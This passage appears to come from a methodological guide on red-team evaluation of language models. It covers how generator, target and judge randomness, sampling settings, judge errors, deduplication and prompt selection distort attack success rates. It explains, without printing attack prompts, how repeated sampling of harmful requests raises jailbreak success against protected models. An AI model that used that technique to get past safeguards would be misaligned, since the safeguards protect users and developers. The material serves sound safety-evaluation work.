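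Whether an OpenAI model accepts temperature and top-p settings depends on whether it reasons before it replies. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The restriction is older than GPT-6. A table that developers compiled in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally took no sampling settings, while GPT-5.2 accepted both with reasoning off. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer found that GPT-5 nano accepted only a temperature of 1.

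Google's change is easier to miss because requests still succeed. Google deprecated the three settings on July 21, 2026, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google says these two models ignore the settings and future generations will return an error. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* also describes them as ignored. It is less clear whether Gemini 4 Argon ignores them, because the documentation of Neon, which passes requests on to Google's models, lists temperature as supported through one interface but not another.

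| Model | Temperature and top-p | Default reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Must be left out | High |
| Claude Opus 5 | Error for any non-default value | High |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Must be left out | Medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off | Medium |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | Minimal |

#### Settings that have no effect

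An error alerts the tester that a model doesn't accept a temperature setting, but a service that relays requests to the model can hide this. OpenRouter, for example, gives developers access to models from many companies through one interface. Anthropic's own interface rejects a non-default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, but OpenRouter ignores the setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5.

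A tester's log can therefore show a temperature that the generator never used. Someone who generated one set of prompts at "0.2" and another at "1.2" through such a service would find little difference between them and might report that temperature does not matter. Published temperature comparisons need checking for this, especially if they used a recent commercial model through an intermediary.

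A tester can check for this problem with a short trial, generating prompts from the same instruction at two very different temperatures and comparing how often the favourite topic comes up. In the running example, topic A's share is 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. With 50 prompts at each temperature, that gap is more than four standard errors, so a working control would almost certainly produce a noticeable difference. Similar shares would suggest that the setting does nothing, provided the instruction leaves the topic open.

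The model name in the log can be misleading in the same way. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a tester who reruns an old script that requests 3.7 gets prompts from 3.8 under the old name.

#### Where temperature experiments are still possible

There is little direct evidence on how the generator's temperature affects the attack success rate, and the removal of these settings makes it harder to collect. Testers can still test this with an open-weight generator on their own machines, or with one of the GPT-6 models that let them turn reasoning off. With those GPT-6 models, reasoning should be off for every set of prompts, because comparing a high-temperature set made without reasoning to an ordinary set made with it would mix the effects of temperature and reasoning.

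The tester should report repeats, valid prompts and ASR for each temperature, because a change in any one of them can explain a change in the others. In the running example without quotas, about 120 prompts per temperature would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 7.6% and 19.9%. Equal topic quotas shrink the difference to 23.3% versus 26.7%, so the experiment would need to be much larger, with about 2,000 prompts per temperature for the same chance of detection. For most testers, it is simpler to keep the temperature fixed and put the effort into quotas.

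### Reasoning effort as the remaining setting

Google suggests that developers use the thinking level, its name for reasoning effort, to control how predictable the output is. But reasoning effort can't replace temperature, because it changes how much the model reasons before it writes a prompt, and the model still samples its tokens at random. More reasoning could make prompts more alike if the model keeps settling on the same "best" idea, or more varied if it uses the extra reasoning to look for new ones.

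Bloom provides the most direct evidence on the effect of reasoning effort. In their experiment on political bias, Gupta and colleagues also compared the scenarios that Claude Opus 4.1 wrote with reasoning off, at medium effort and at high effort. They conclude in the main text of their post that reasoning does not meaningfully affect the distribution of scenarios, but they report in the appendix that turning reasoning off produced an almost perfect balance across the political spectrum, the most even of any version they tried.

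Part of the disagreement may come from what "distribution" refers to. The mix of topics hardly changed in any version of the experiment, but the political slant of the questions did. A model sorted the questions by slant into five classes, from strongly conservative through neutral to strongly Democratic. The appendix is more specific, so testers should assume that switching reasoning off can change the content of a set. The post does not explain why this happened, and the experiment covers only one generator, from 2025, and one subject.

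A shift in the mix of questions can easily change a result. In a hypothetical example, a target model gives a biased answer to 30% of strongly slanted questions, 10% of mildly slanted ones and 5% of neutral ones. If the test set has five equally common classes, two strongly slanted, two mildly slanted and one neutral, the measured rate of bias is 17%. If 40% of the questions are neutral, 40% mildly slanted and 20% strongly slanted, the measured rate is 12%.

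Reasoning effort can also affect how target models rank against each other. In Bloom's test of self-preference, the rankings of the Claude models agreed least when Gupta and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the model running the test. Kendall's W was 0.38 across four effort levels, compared with an average of 0.25 for four random orders, so the agreement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Claude Sonnet 4's rank was particularly sensitive to effort. The model running the test does more than write scenarios, so the experiment does not show how much of the shift came from the prompts themselves.

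#### Broken prompts at either end

Reasoning effort can also affect whether a prompt is usable. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally includes internal markup in its visible reply, according to Anthropic. A tester who stores the reply without checking it could send that markup to every target. Anthropic advises developers to use a low effort level where they can, instead of turning reasoning off.

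When reasoning is on, the tokens Claude Fable 5.2 uses for it count towards the maximum output length, so a request with a tight limit can end before the model has written any of the prompt. Anthropic recommends a higher limit or a lower effort level. A fixed limit would be a particular problem when comparing effort levels, because it could remove more prompts at high effort, probably the ones that needed the most reasoning.

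Prompt instructions do not reliably limit reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1 usually answers without deliberating when asked to, but in Anthropic's tests Claude Fable 5.2 still reasoned at medium effort or above when given such a request. Reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, so testers cannot use it to repeat Bloom's comparison with reasoning switched off.

#### Defaults and labels

A tester who leaves out the effort setting gets the model's default, which varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Claude Fable 5.2 to high. If a tester switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without setting the effort, the request still succeeds, but the new generator runs one level higher. Any difference between the two prompt sets then reflects both the model and the effort. Anthropic also changed the default for reasoning, from off in Claude Opus 4.8 to on in Claude Opus 5.

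Setting the effort explicitly solves only part of this problem, because the same label can stand for different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 and advises developers to retest the levels. "Medium" is even less likely to mean the same thing across Claude, GPT and Gemini. If the interface reports how many reasoning tokens the generator used, it is useful to record that number with the label.

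The logged reasoning effort may also differ from the effort actually used. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its general reasoning-effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models, although developers could set the effort through a different field. For prompt sets made with these models through OpenRouter before that date, the tester needs to check which field the script used. If it used only the general setting, the prompts were generated at the default effort.

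## Separating the generator's randomness from the target's and the judge's

A red-team test can involve three models, each sampling its output at random. On a second run, the generator may write different prompts, the target may answer the same prompt differently, and the judge may give the same reply a different verdict. If a tester repeats the whole test and the attack success rate (ASR) moves from 28% to 33%, any of the three could have caused the change.

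### Three temperatures, three experiments

The generator, target and judge each have their own temperature, so a paper that reports "a temperature of 1" has to specify which model. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), for example, study a "generation temperature", which is the target's temperature while an attack method searches for prompts that work. Readers could easily mistake it for the generator's. Their settings also include two temperatures for the judge but none for a generator, so the study provides no evidence about the generator's temperature.

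To find out how much each model contributes, a tester can hold part of the test fixed and repeat the rest:

1. Store the replies and send each one to the judge several times. Only the judge can cause a change in the verdict.
2. Store the prompts and collect several new replies to each. The target and the judge can now both cause changes.
3. Run the construction procedure again to get new prompts. All three models can now cause changes.

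The order matters because each experiment includes the noise from the ones before it. Suppose a tester generates prompts at two temperatures and measures ASRs of 28% and 33%. If the ASR also moves by five points when the tester collects new replies to the same prompts, the comparison provides little evidence about the generator.

The second experiment is harder with multi-turn conversations, because the generator also plays the user and can change its messages in response to the target. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 Bloom scenarios five times, and the variation they measured comes from the generator, the target and the judge together. For tests with a single exchange, Bloom can send the same system prompt and user message every time, which removes the generator's variation.

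### One try or many

The effect of the target's randomness on the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many replies the tester collects for each prompt and how they count failures. Single-try ASR is the share of prompts that fail when each gets one reply. Any-of-K ASR is the share of prompts for which at least one of K replies fails.

Suppose the target fails on a given prompt with probability p each time, independently. Each reply is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and all K are acceptable with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

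1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to 98%. A prompt that the target handles safely 99 times out of 100 would almost certainly count as a success for the attacker.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival on the same target, Llama 2 13B. For its own method, the paper collected eight replies under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 per prompt, and used the reply that a scoring model rated highest. The rival method got one reply per prompt. The first figure is therefore close to the rate at which at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the second is the success rate for a single reply, so the gap does not show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival 392 tries as well.

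They also checked whether the sampling settings themselves made the target more vulnerable, as the earlier paper had claimed. For the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, they collected 49 replies to each of the same 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings, or 240,100 replies per model. The single-try ASR stayed near 0.2 under every setting except the highest temperatures. The any-of-49 ASR rose with the target's temperature, and also when top-k or top-p allowed more tokens.

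The two results are consistent because a higher temperature spread the failures over more prompts. Many prompts became less likely to cause a failure, while others that had almost never caused one now did so occasionally.

| Target's temperature | Failure rate per prompt | Single-try ASR | Any-of-49 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 prompts at 100%, 80 at 0% | 20% | 20% |
| High | 20 prompts at 80%, 80 at 5% | 20% | 93.5% |

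The example also shows that a tester cannot calculate an any-of-K rate from the average. Putting p = 0.2 into the formula gives almost 100% in both rows. The tester has to apply the formula to each prompt separately and then average the results.

The counting rule can even reverse which of two targets looks safer. With one try per prompt, a target that fails on 1% of its replies to every prompt has a measured failure rate of 1%, against 20% for the low-temperature target in the table. With 392 tries per prompt, its rate rises to 98%, while the low-temperature target's stays at 20%.

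Repeated tries can make a simple method look as effective as a sophisticated one. Another team had reported a single-try ASR of 31% for Llama 2 7B on 160 plain requests, and 88% for the best specialised method in its study. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a target temperature of 2, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of them. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a method that gets 50 tries should at least beat sending the plain request 50 times.

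Both rates are valid, but the single-try rate describes what happens when someone asks once, and the any-of-K rate describes what happens when someone keeps asking. Panfilov and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of 25 attempts worked, so their success rates are not comparable with the single-reply rates in the faithfulness test by Alotaibi and colleagues. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often don't define their success rate clearly and omit the calculation from their published code. Testers who store every reply and verdict, rather than only whether a prompt ever succeeded, can calculate both rates later.

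### How the target's temperature changes the result

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect on newer models. They sent 100 plain harmful requests to four targets, two of which had extra protection against misuse. The table gives the ASR for one reply per request and for any of 1,000 replies.

| Target | One reply, temp. 0 | One reply, temp. 0.7 | One reply, temp. 1 | Any of 1,000, temp. 0.7 | Any of 1,000, temp. 1 |
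|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 7% | 7% | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 12% | 12% | 61% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, protected | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, protected | 0% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Temperature made little difference to single replies. Even the four-point gap for Llama 3.1 8B amounts to only four of the 100 requests. Across all their experiments, Beyer and colleagues measured an ASR of 16.4% when the target always took its top-scoring token and 14.1% when it sampled. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063), so a small effect remains possible.

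With 1,000 replies, the attack success rate was higher at a temperature of 1 than at 0.7 for three of the four targets. In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, temperatures near 1 worked best, and replies soon became incoherent at higher temperatures.

#### Refusals that flip

An average can stay stable even when results on many individual prompts change. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected five replies to each of 876 harmful requests at four target temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests whose five labels were not all the same.

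| Target's temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

These flip rates depend on the number of replies. If a target complies with a request 10% of the time and otherwise refuses, the chance of getting both outcomes is 41% with five replies and 88% with 20. When Larsen pooled all 20 replies to each request, the flip rates rose to between 18% and 28%.

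Flip rates also depend on the labels. Averaged over the four targets, the pooled flip rate was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as a failure and to 11.4% when he counted it as a refusal. Many of the flips were therefore between refusal and partial compliance.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a single reply gets the same label as the majority of all five. Agreement was 98.7% at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at 1. With three replies, it rose to 99.7% and 94.8%. These figures are slightly too high, because the replies being tested are among the five that decide the majority. One reply seems to be enough to classify most requests at a temperature of 0 but to misclassify about one in ten at 1.

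The construction procedure also affects this noise. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. A quota that adds copyright prompts would therefore make repeated runs vary more, even with the same target and judge. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Bloom, where scores were stable for scenarios that nearly always or nearly never brought out the behaviour and varied most for those in between. This is partly because the variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes, and this is highest when p is 50%.

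#### Flips that came from the judge

Some of the flips in the table came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five character-for-character identical replies to 154 of the requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets (5.8%). It did so for only one of 643 such sets from Llama 3.1 8B (0.2%). Larsen had left the judge's temperature at its default of 1, which probably contributed to the mixed labels.

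At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore due to the judge alone. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would have produced about 51 flips even with identical replies from the target. This estimate is rough, because requests that always get an identical reply may be easier or harder to judge than the rest. Even so, a tester who wants to measure the target's randomness has to measure the judge's first.

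### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. The first section gave the formula for the effect on the ASR. With a true failure rate α, a true positive rate (TPR) for the real failures caught and a false positive rate (FPR) for the acceptable replies wrongly flagged, it reads

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

In the running example, the target's true failure rate is 28.3%. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% would report 0.9 × 28.3% + 0.1 × 71.7% = 32.7%. The same judge would report a true rate of 2% as 11.6%, almost six times the true rate, because nearly all the replies are acceptable and it wrongly flags 10% of them. At high failure rates, the reported rate is too low, so a true 80% becomes 74%.

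Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to reverse the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Here that gives (32.7% − 10%) / 80% = 28.3%. The tester has to estimate the two error rates from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty to the result. With 600 prompts, the uncorrected 32.7% has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. If people label 100 failures and 100 acceptable replies, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points for the corrected rate. With those labels, testing more prompts could never bring it below 2.9 points, so once the prompt set is large enough, adding human labels helps more than adding prompts.

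The correction works only if the error rates apply to the target under test. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that accuracy varied with the target, the topic and the way the prompts had been produced. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals that are easy to classify. The variation between targets is still a serious problem for comparisons, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to justify using one set of human labels to correct the results of several models.

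False alarms also add up when a target gets many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies at random, a target that never fails would have an any-of-50 ASR of 39% and an any-of-392 ASR of 98%. Real false alarms are less evenly spread, but Schwinn and colleagues found that methods based on heavy resampling gain a lot from the judge's mistakes. The any-of-1,000 figures from Beyer and colleagues could be inflated in the same way.

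#### Swapping the judge

If the prompts and replies stay the same, any change in the ASR when the judge changes must come from the judge. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested this with Garak, an open-source program that sends prompts from 25 categories to a model and reports an ASR for each category. They scored the same replies from three targets with both Garak's own judges, which are mostly simple rules such as a search for typical refusal phrases, and a language model, Grok 4.1.

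The two kinds of judge disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. In one category they disagreed on 97%. Disagreement does not always change the ASR, since two judges can each flag 30 replies out of 100 and agree on only 20 of them. But at 97%, one judge flagged almost exactly the replies that the other did not.

Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, to check which judge was right in the 22 categories. Garak's rules matched its verdicts 72% of the time and Grok matched them 89% of the time, although the rules did better in four categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 93% of 200 replies. A majority vote of three model judges scored 88%, slightly below Grok alone, so adding weaker judges did not help.

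They also report that the ASR can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. They based the width of each interval on the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so the ASR would move that far only if all the disagreements went in the same direction.

#### Why high agreement can mislead

Judges can agree on most replies and still produce very different failure rates. Larsen had both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B label about 35,000 replies, and they agreed on 89%. Llama labelled 5.6% of the replies as full compliance and Claude 8.3%, so an attack success rate based on that label would be almost 50% higher with Claude as the judge.

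The agreement was high mainly because most replies were plain refusals. Two judges that each flagged a random 3% of replies would agree 94% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives the same warning about consistency checks on safety judges. A measure such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is more informative. It was 0.62 for Larsen's two judges.

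### The judge's temperature and repeated verdicts

A tester can ask the judge for several verdicts on the same reply, but then needs a rule for combining them. If the judge flags a reply with probability q on each call, the chance that k independent verdicts all flag it is qᵏ. The table compares three rules for five verdicts.

| Chance of a flag on each call | All five must flag | At least three must flag | Any one is enough |
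|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 1% | 41% |

Monteuuis and colleagues used the strictest rule. They took prompts produced by four attack methods, tested them on five small and medium-sized targets, and collected up to ten verdicts from one of two Llama Guard models. A prompt counted as a success only if every verdict was "harmful".

According to the paper's summary, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 percentage points. In the paper's results, the ASR instead fell by 15 to 54 points, with the largest fall, from 86% to 32%, occurring when all ten verdicts had to agree.

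A fall in ASR is expected. At a temperature of 0, the judges repeated the same verdict every time, so ten verdicts gave the same ASR as one. At a temperature of 1, the judge occasionally gives a different verdict, and one dissenting verdict in ten is enough to stop a reply from counting as a success. If the judge had flagged each of the successful replies 91% of the time, that alone would have cut the ASR from 86% to about 32%.

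When the judge gives a single verdict per reply, a higher judge temperature could raise or lower the ASR. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to "harmful" and 40% to "safe", it will always flag the reply at a temperature of 0 but only 60% of the time at 1. If it assigns 30% to "harmful" and 70% to "safe", the chance of a flag rises from 0% to 30%. The net effect depends on which kind of borderline reply is more common.

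The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the prompt sets seem to have been very small. The main text refers to a set of ten prompts, where one changed result moves the ASR by ten points, but an appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 prompts. The ASRs quoted in the text, such as 86%, 32%, 96% and 80%, are all even, as they would be with five runs of each of ten prompts. Monteuuis and colleagues also conclude that papers need not report the target's temperature, because it changed the ASR by at most 18 points and in no consistent direction, but results from so few prompts are weak evidence for leaving it out.

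Their advice to require more than five unanimous verdicts is also questionable. They regard the single-verdict ASR as inflated because it was 12 to 24 points higher than the ten-verdict ASR, but they had no human labels to show which was more accurate. Requiring unanimity removes real failures along with false alarms. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and its errors are independent across calls. Requiring ten unanimous verdicts would catch only 35% of real failures, so a true rate of 28.3% would be reported as 9.9%. A majority vote would give a result close to 28.3%.

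In practice, a judge's mistakes are rarely independent. If it always mistakes a certain kind of refusal for compliance, a vote among eleven of its verdicts will be wrong too. Repeating verdicts reduces the random part of the error, but the rest can be found only by comparing the verdicts with human labels.

#### How many verdicts

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives an idea of how many verdicts a stable majority needs, though its data come from outside safety testing. For each of 29 questions, Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority, and it took 11 verdicts to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and their order was shuffled between calls, so some of the disagreement came from a preference for whichever answer was first.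 A judge that looks at one reply at a time, most of them clear refusals, should need fewer verdicts.

One verdict per reply is often enough to estimate an average over many prompts. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' stored answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because most changes cancelled out. Repeated verdicts are more useful when the tester wants to know which prompts succeeded.

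#### What a temperature of 0 achieves

A temperature of 0 and a fixed model version, which Yorke's judge used, do not guarantee identical verdicts. Monteuuis and colleagues sent harmless questions ten times each to two Claude models at a temperature of 0. Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. A temperature of 0 still makes verdicts more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at 0 and as little as 70% of the time at 1.

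Verdicts can be more consistent without being more accurate. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), lowering the temperature of a Qwen judge made its verdicts more consistent across calls but almost five times as sensitive to the wording of its instructions. At low temperature, a judge gives each borderline case the same verdict on every call, and a small change in wording can flip many of those verdicts at once.

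Many leading commercial models no longer accept a temperature setting, so testers who use them as judges can only measure the noise by repeating verdicts on stored replies. Gupta and colleagues did this for Bloom by collecting five scores for each of 50 transcripts from several judges. Scores from Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially with reasoning off and on transcripts with high average scores. Noise matters more near the high end because a score of 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour in Bloom, so a shift between 6 and 7 changes the result.

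In a separate check on 40 transcripts, Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched human scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped these two models. A tester who switches to another judge therefore needs to repeat both checks.

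## Filtering, freezing and archiving the prompt set

Testers usually remove repeated prompts from a generator's output and discard those that do not test the intended behaviour. Sometimes they keep only the prompts that succeeded as attacks. Each step changes the mix of prompts and can therefore change the attack success rate (ASR). Testers also have to decide what to store, because running the generator again almost never produces the same prompts.

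### Removing near-duplicates

Software can easily find prompts that are identical when it ignores capitals, spacing and punctuation. Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity, such as shared word sequences or closeness in meaning, and a threshold above which two prompts count as the same. The tester then keeps one prompt from each group of matches.

Removing near-duplicates can change the balance of a set. In the running example, topic C has 100 direct requests, on which the target fails 40% of the time, and 100 role-play requests, on which it fails 80% of the time. Suppose 60 of the role-play requests are variations on one story and the tester keeps only one of them. Topic C then has 100 direct and 41 role-play requests, and its expected failure rate drops from 60% to 52%.

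The tester can avoid this by generating replacements until each type of request is back at its quota. If the generator keeps producing the same story, the tester can instead weight the 41 remaining requests so that they count as 100. When several generators contribute prompts, the tester should use the same similarity threshold for all of them and choose it before seeing any results.

### Checking that each prompt tests what it claims

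A prompt is valid if fully complying with it would count as a failure under the written definition. Many published prompts do not pass this check. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear violation among the ten prompts on OpenAI's political rules from the first section. The most common problem was that the prompts asked whether the model *could* or *would* do something forbidden, rather than asking it to do so. One asked whether the model could assist in building an AI system for political lobbying, which a model could answer by saying yes and outlining the usual steps, without lobbying anyone.

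The team that wrote the prompts reported an ASR above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and concluded that OpenAI's prohibition was not working. But a target model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine prompts would have an ASR of 90%.

Harmless prompts can also distort comparisons, because they penalise targets that answer reasonable questions. Suppose 120 of 600 prompts are harmless and the judge counts every helpful answer as a failure. Two targets each fail on 10% of the 480 valid prompts. If one answers all the harmless prompts and the other refuses half of them, their ASRs are 28% and 18%, and the second looks safer only because it is overcautious.

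If models comply unexpectedly often with plain requests, with no attack technique added, some of the prompts may not be asking for anything forbidden. The ten political prompts came from a collection of 160, and the other team's targets complied with 31% to 52% of these when asked directly. In categories such as adult content, the rate was 80% to 94%. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the adult-content prompts, they found questions that no reasonable reading of the rules forbids, such as how to use adult dating apps successfully.

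The tester should read the prompts that most models answer rather than delete them automatically. A prompt may get many answers because it is harmless or because it exposes a real weakness, and the tester can tell which only by reading it. Ideally, the person reading it does not know how any target replied.

If the set is too large to read in full, the tester can estimate its quality from a random sample. If 10 of 100 sampled prompts are invalid, an estimated 10% of the whole set is invalid, with a standard error of three percentage points. The tester can then report the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the borderline prompts in the sample, to show how much the result depends on how strictly the definition of a valid prompt is interpreted.

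### Keeping only the prompts that worked

Running all the prompts once and keeping only those that made the target fail inflates the ASR. Suppose a pool has 600 prompts, half of which succeed 10% of the time and half 50% of the time. With one reply per prompt, about 30 of the weaker prompts and 150 of the stronger ones succeed, for an ASR of 30%.

If the tester keeps these 180 prompts and reports the replies that led to their selection, the ASR is 100% by construction. With new replies to the same prompts, about 3 of the weaker and 75 of the stronger ones succeed again, so the ASR is 43%. It drops because many prompts succeeded the first time by luck, but it stays above the pool's 30% because the selection favoured strong prompts.

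In general, if p is a prompt's chance of success and E stands for the average over the pool, the expected ASR with new replies after selection on one success is

E[p²] / E[p].

Here that is 0.13 / 0.30 = 43%. A tester can also demand several successes in a row.

| Successes in a row required | Prompts kept | ASR with new replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 30% |
| 1 | 180 | 43% |
| 2 | 78 | 48% |
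| 3 | 38 | 50% |

A stricter rule leaves mostly the stronger prompts, so the results become more repeatable but less representative of what the generator writes.

#### How selection biases a comparison

Suppose the tester selected the 180 prompts on target A and now runs them on target B. Over the whole pool, B also fails 30% of the time, with a 10% failure rate on half the prompts and 50% on the other half, but which prompts are hard for B is unrelated to which are hard for A. The 180 prompts are then an ordinary sample for B, so B fails on 30% of them while A fails on 43%. Target A looks 13 points worse although the two are equally vulnerable. If exactly the same prompts were hard for both targets, both would score 43% and the bias would disappear. Real targets probably fall somewhere in between.

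Sampling new replies from A removes the effect of luck but not this bias, because the prompts still match A's weaknesses. A similar mistake can make a new model version look better than the old one. If a developer collects prompts that the current version fails on and tests the next version on them, the failure rate falls from 100% to 43% even if the two versions are identical.

The simplest remedy is to keep every valid prompt, whether or not it succeeded. If testing them all is too expensive, the tester can select prompts using models that are neither in the comparison nor closely related to any model in it. The resulting ASR describes only difficult prompts, so the report should include the selection rule and the share of prompts that passed. Testers can still select prompts on the target itself to find failures or to check whether a developer has fixed a known one.

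#### How strict the selection was

Monteuuis and colleagues measured how the selection rule affects published attack methods that try many versions of a prompt and stop when one works. They changed the requirement for success from one "harmful" verdict to ten in a row, then measured the attack success rate (ASR) under the rule described earlier, which requires ten unanimous verdicts.

The stricter selection threshold raised this ASR by 12 to 30 percentage points. It also nearly closed the gap between the one-verdict and ten-verdict ASRs in most cases. Two papers that use the same attack could therefore report ASRs up to 30 points apart if neither disclosed its threshold. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the prompt sets are small, but the direction is as expected from the table above.

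These searches continue after a failed candidate, and one method can try up to 10,000 candidates. A stricter threshold therefore makes the attacker search longer for each request, rather than just shrinking the set. Monteuuis and colleagues consider the ASR from a strict threshold more reliable. It is a good estimate of how often an attacker can find a dependable prompt, but not of how often a typical prompt succeeds.

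### Why a rerun gives different prompts

A tester who stored the instruction but lost the prompts can't reliably recover them by running the generator again. With ordinary sampling, the random draws differ each time. Setting the temperature to 0 removes those draws, if the model accepts that setting, but the output can still vary.

#### Varying output at a temperature of 0

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the number of requests a server handles together. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

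A server groups requests into batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers. That size depends on how many other people are using the service, which the tester can neither see nor control. As a result, token scores differ slightly between runs. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can reverse their ranking, and all the text that follows may change too.

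*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending one prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different completions, according to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum. When the software added numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a small Qwen model's top-scoring token. They ran text through the model alone and then in batches of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), and only where the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they repeated the runs without batching, nothing changed.

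Even rare token changes can alter many prompts. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier work on larger models that found changes at 0.3% to 1.3% of token positions. If each token has an independent 0.3% chance of changing, 26% of 100-token prompts and 70% of 400-token prompts will differ on a rerun. At that rate, a generator that first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning will almost never repeat them exactly. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's own tests on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of a small model's answers differed by at least one token between batch sizes of 1 and 32. Further training to widen the gap between the scores of the top two tokens reduced this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

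A quick check can miss the effect of batching. In 256-token texts, it changed the gap between the two best scores at more than half of all positions, but in 512-token texts it had no effect at any batch size tested. The paper attributes this difference to how the software handles certain sizes. A tester who checked only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the model always gives the same output.

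#### What a random seed can fix

A random seed makes the random draws repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that it doesn't remove numerical differences between batches. Removing those requires different software. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes these differences as shifts in the token probabilities, so they can also matter at temperatures above 0. If a token's probability moves from 49.99% to 50.01%, the same random number may select a different token.

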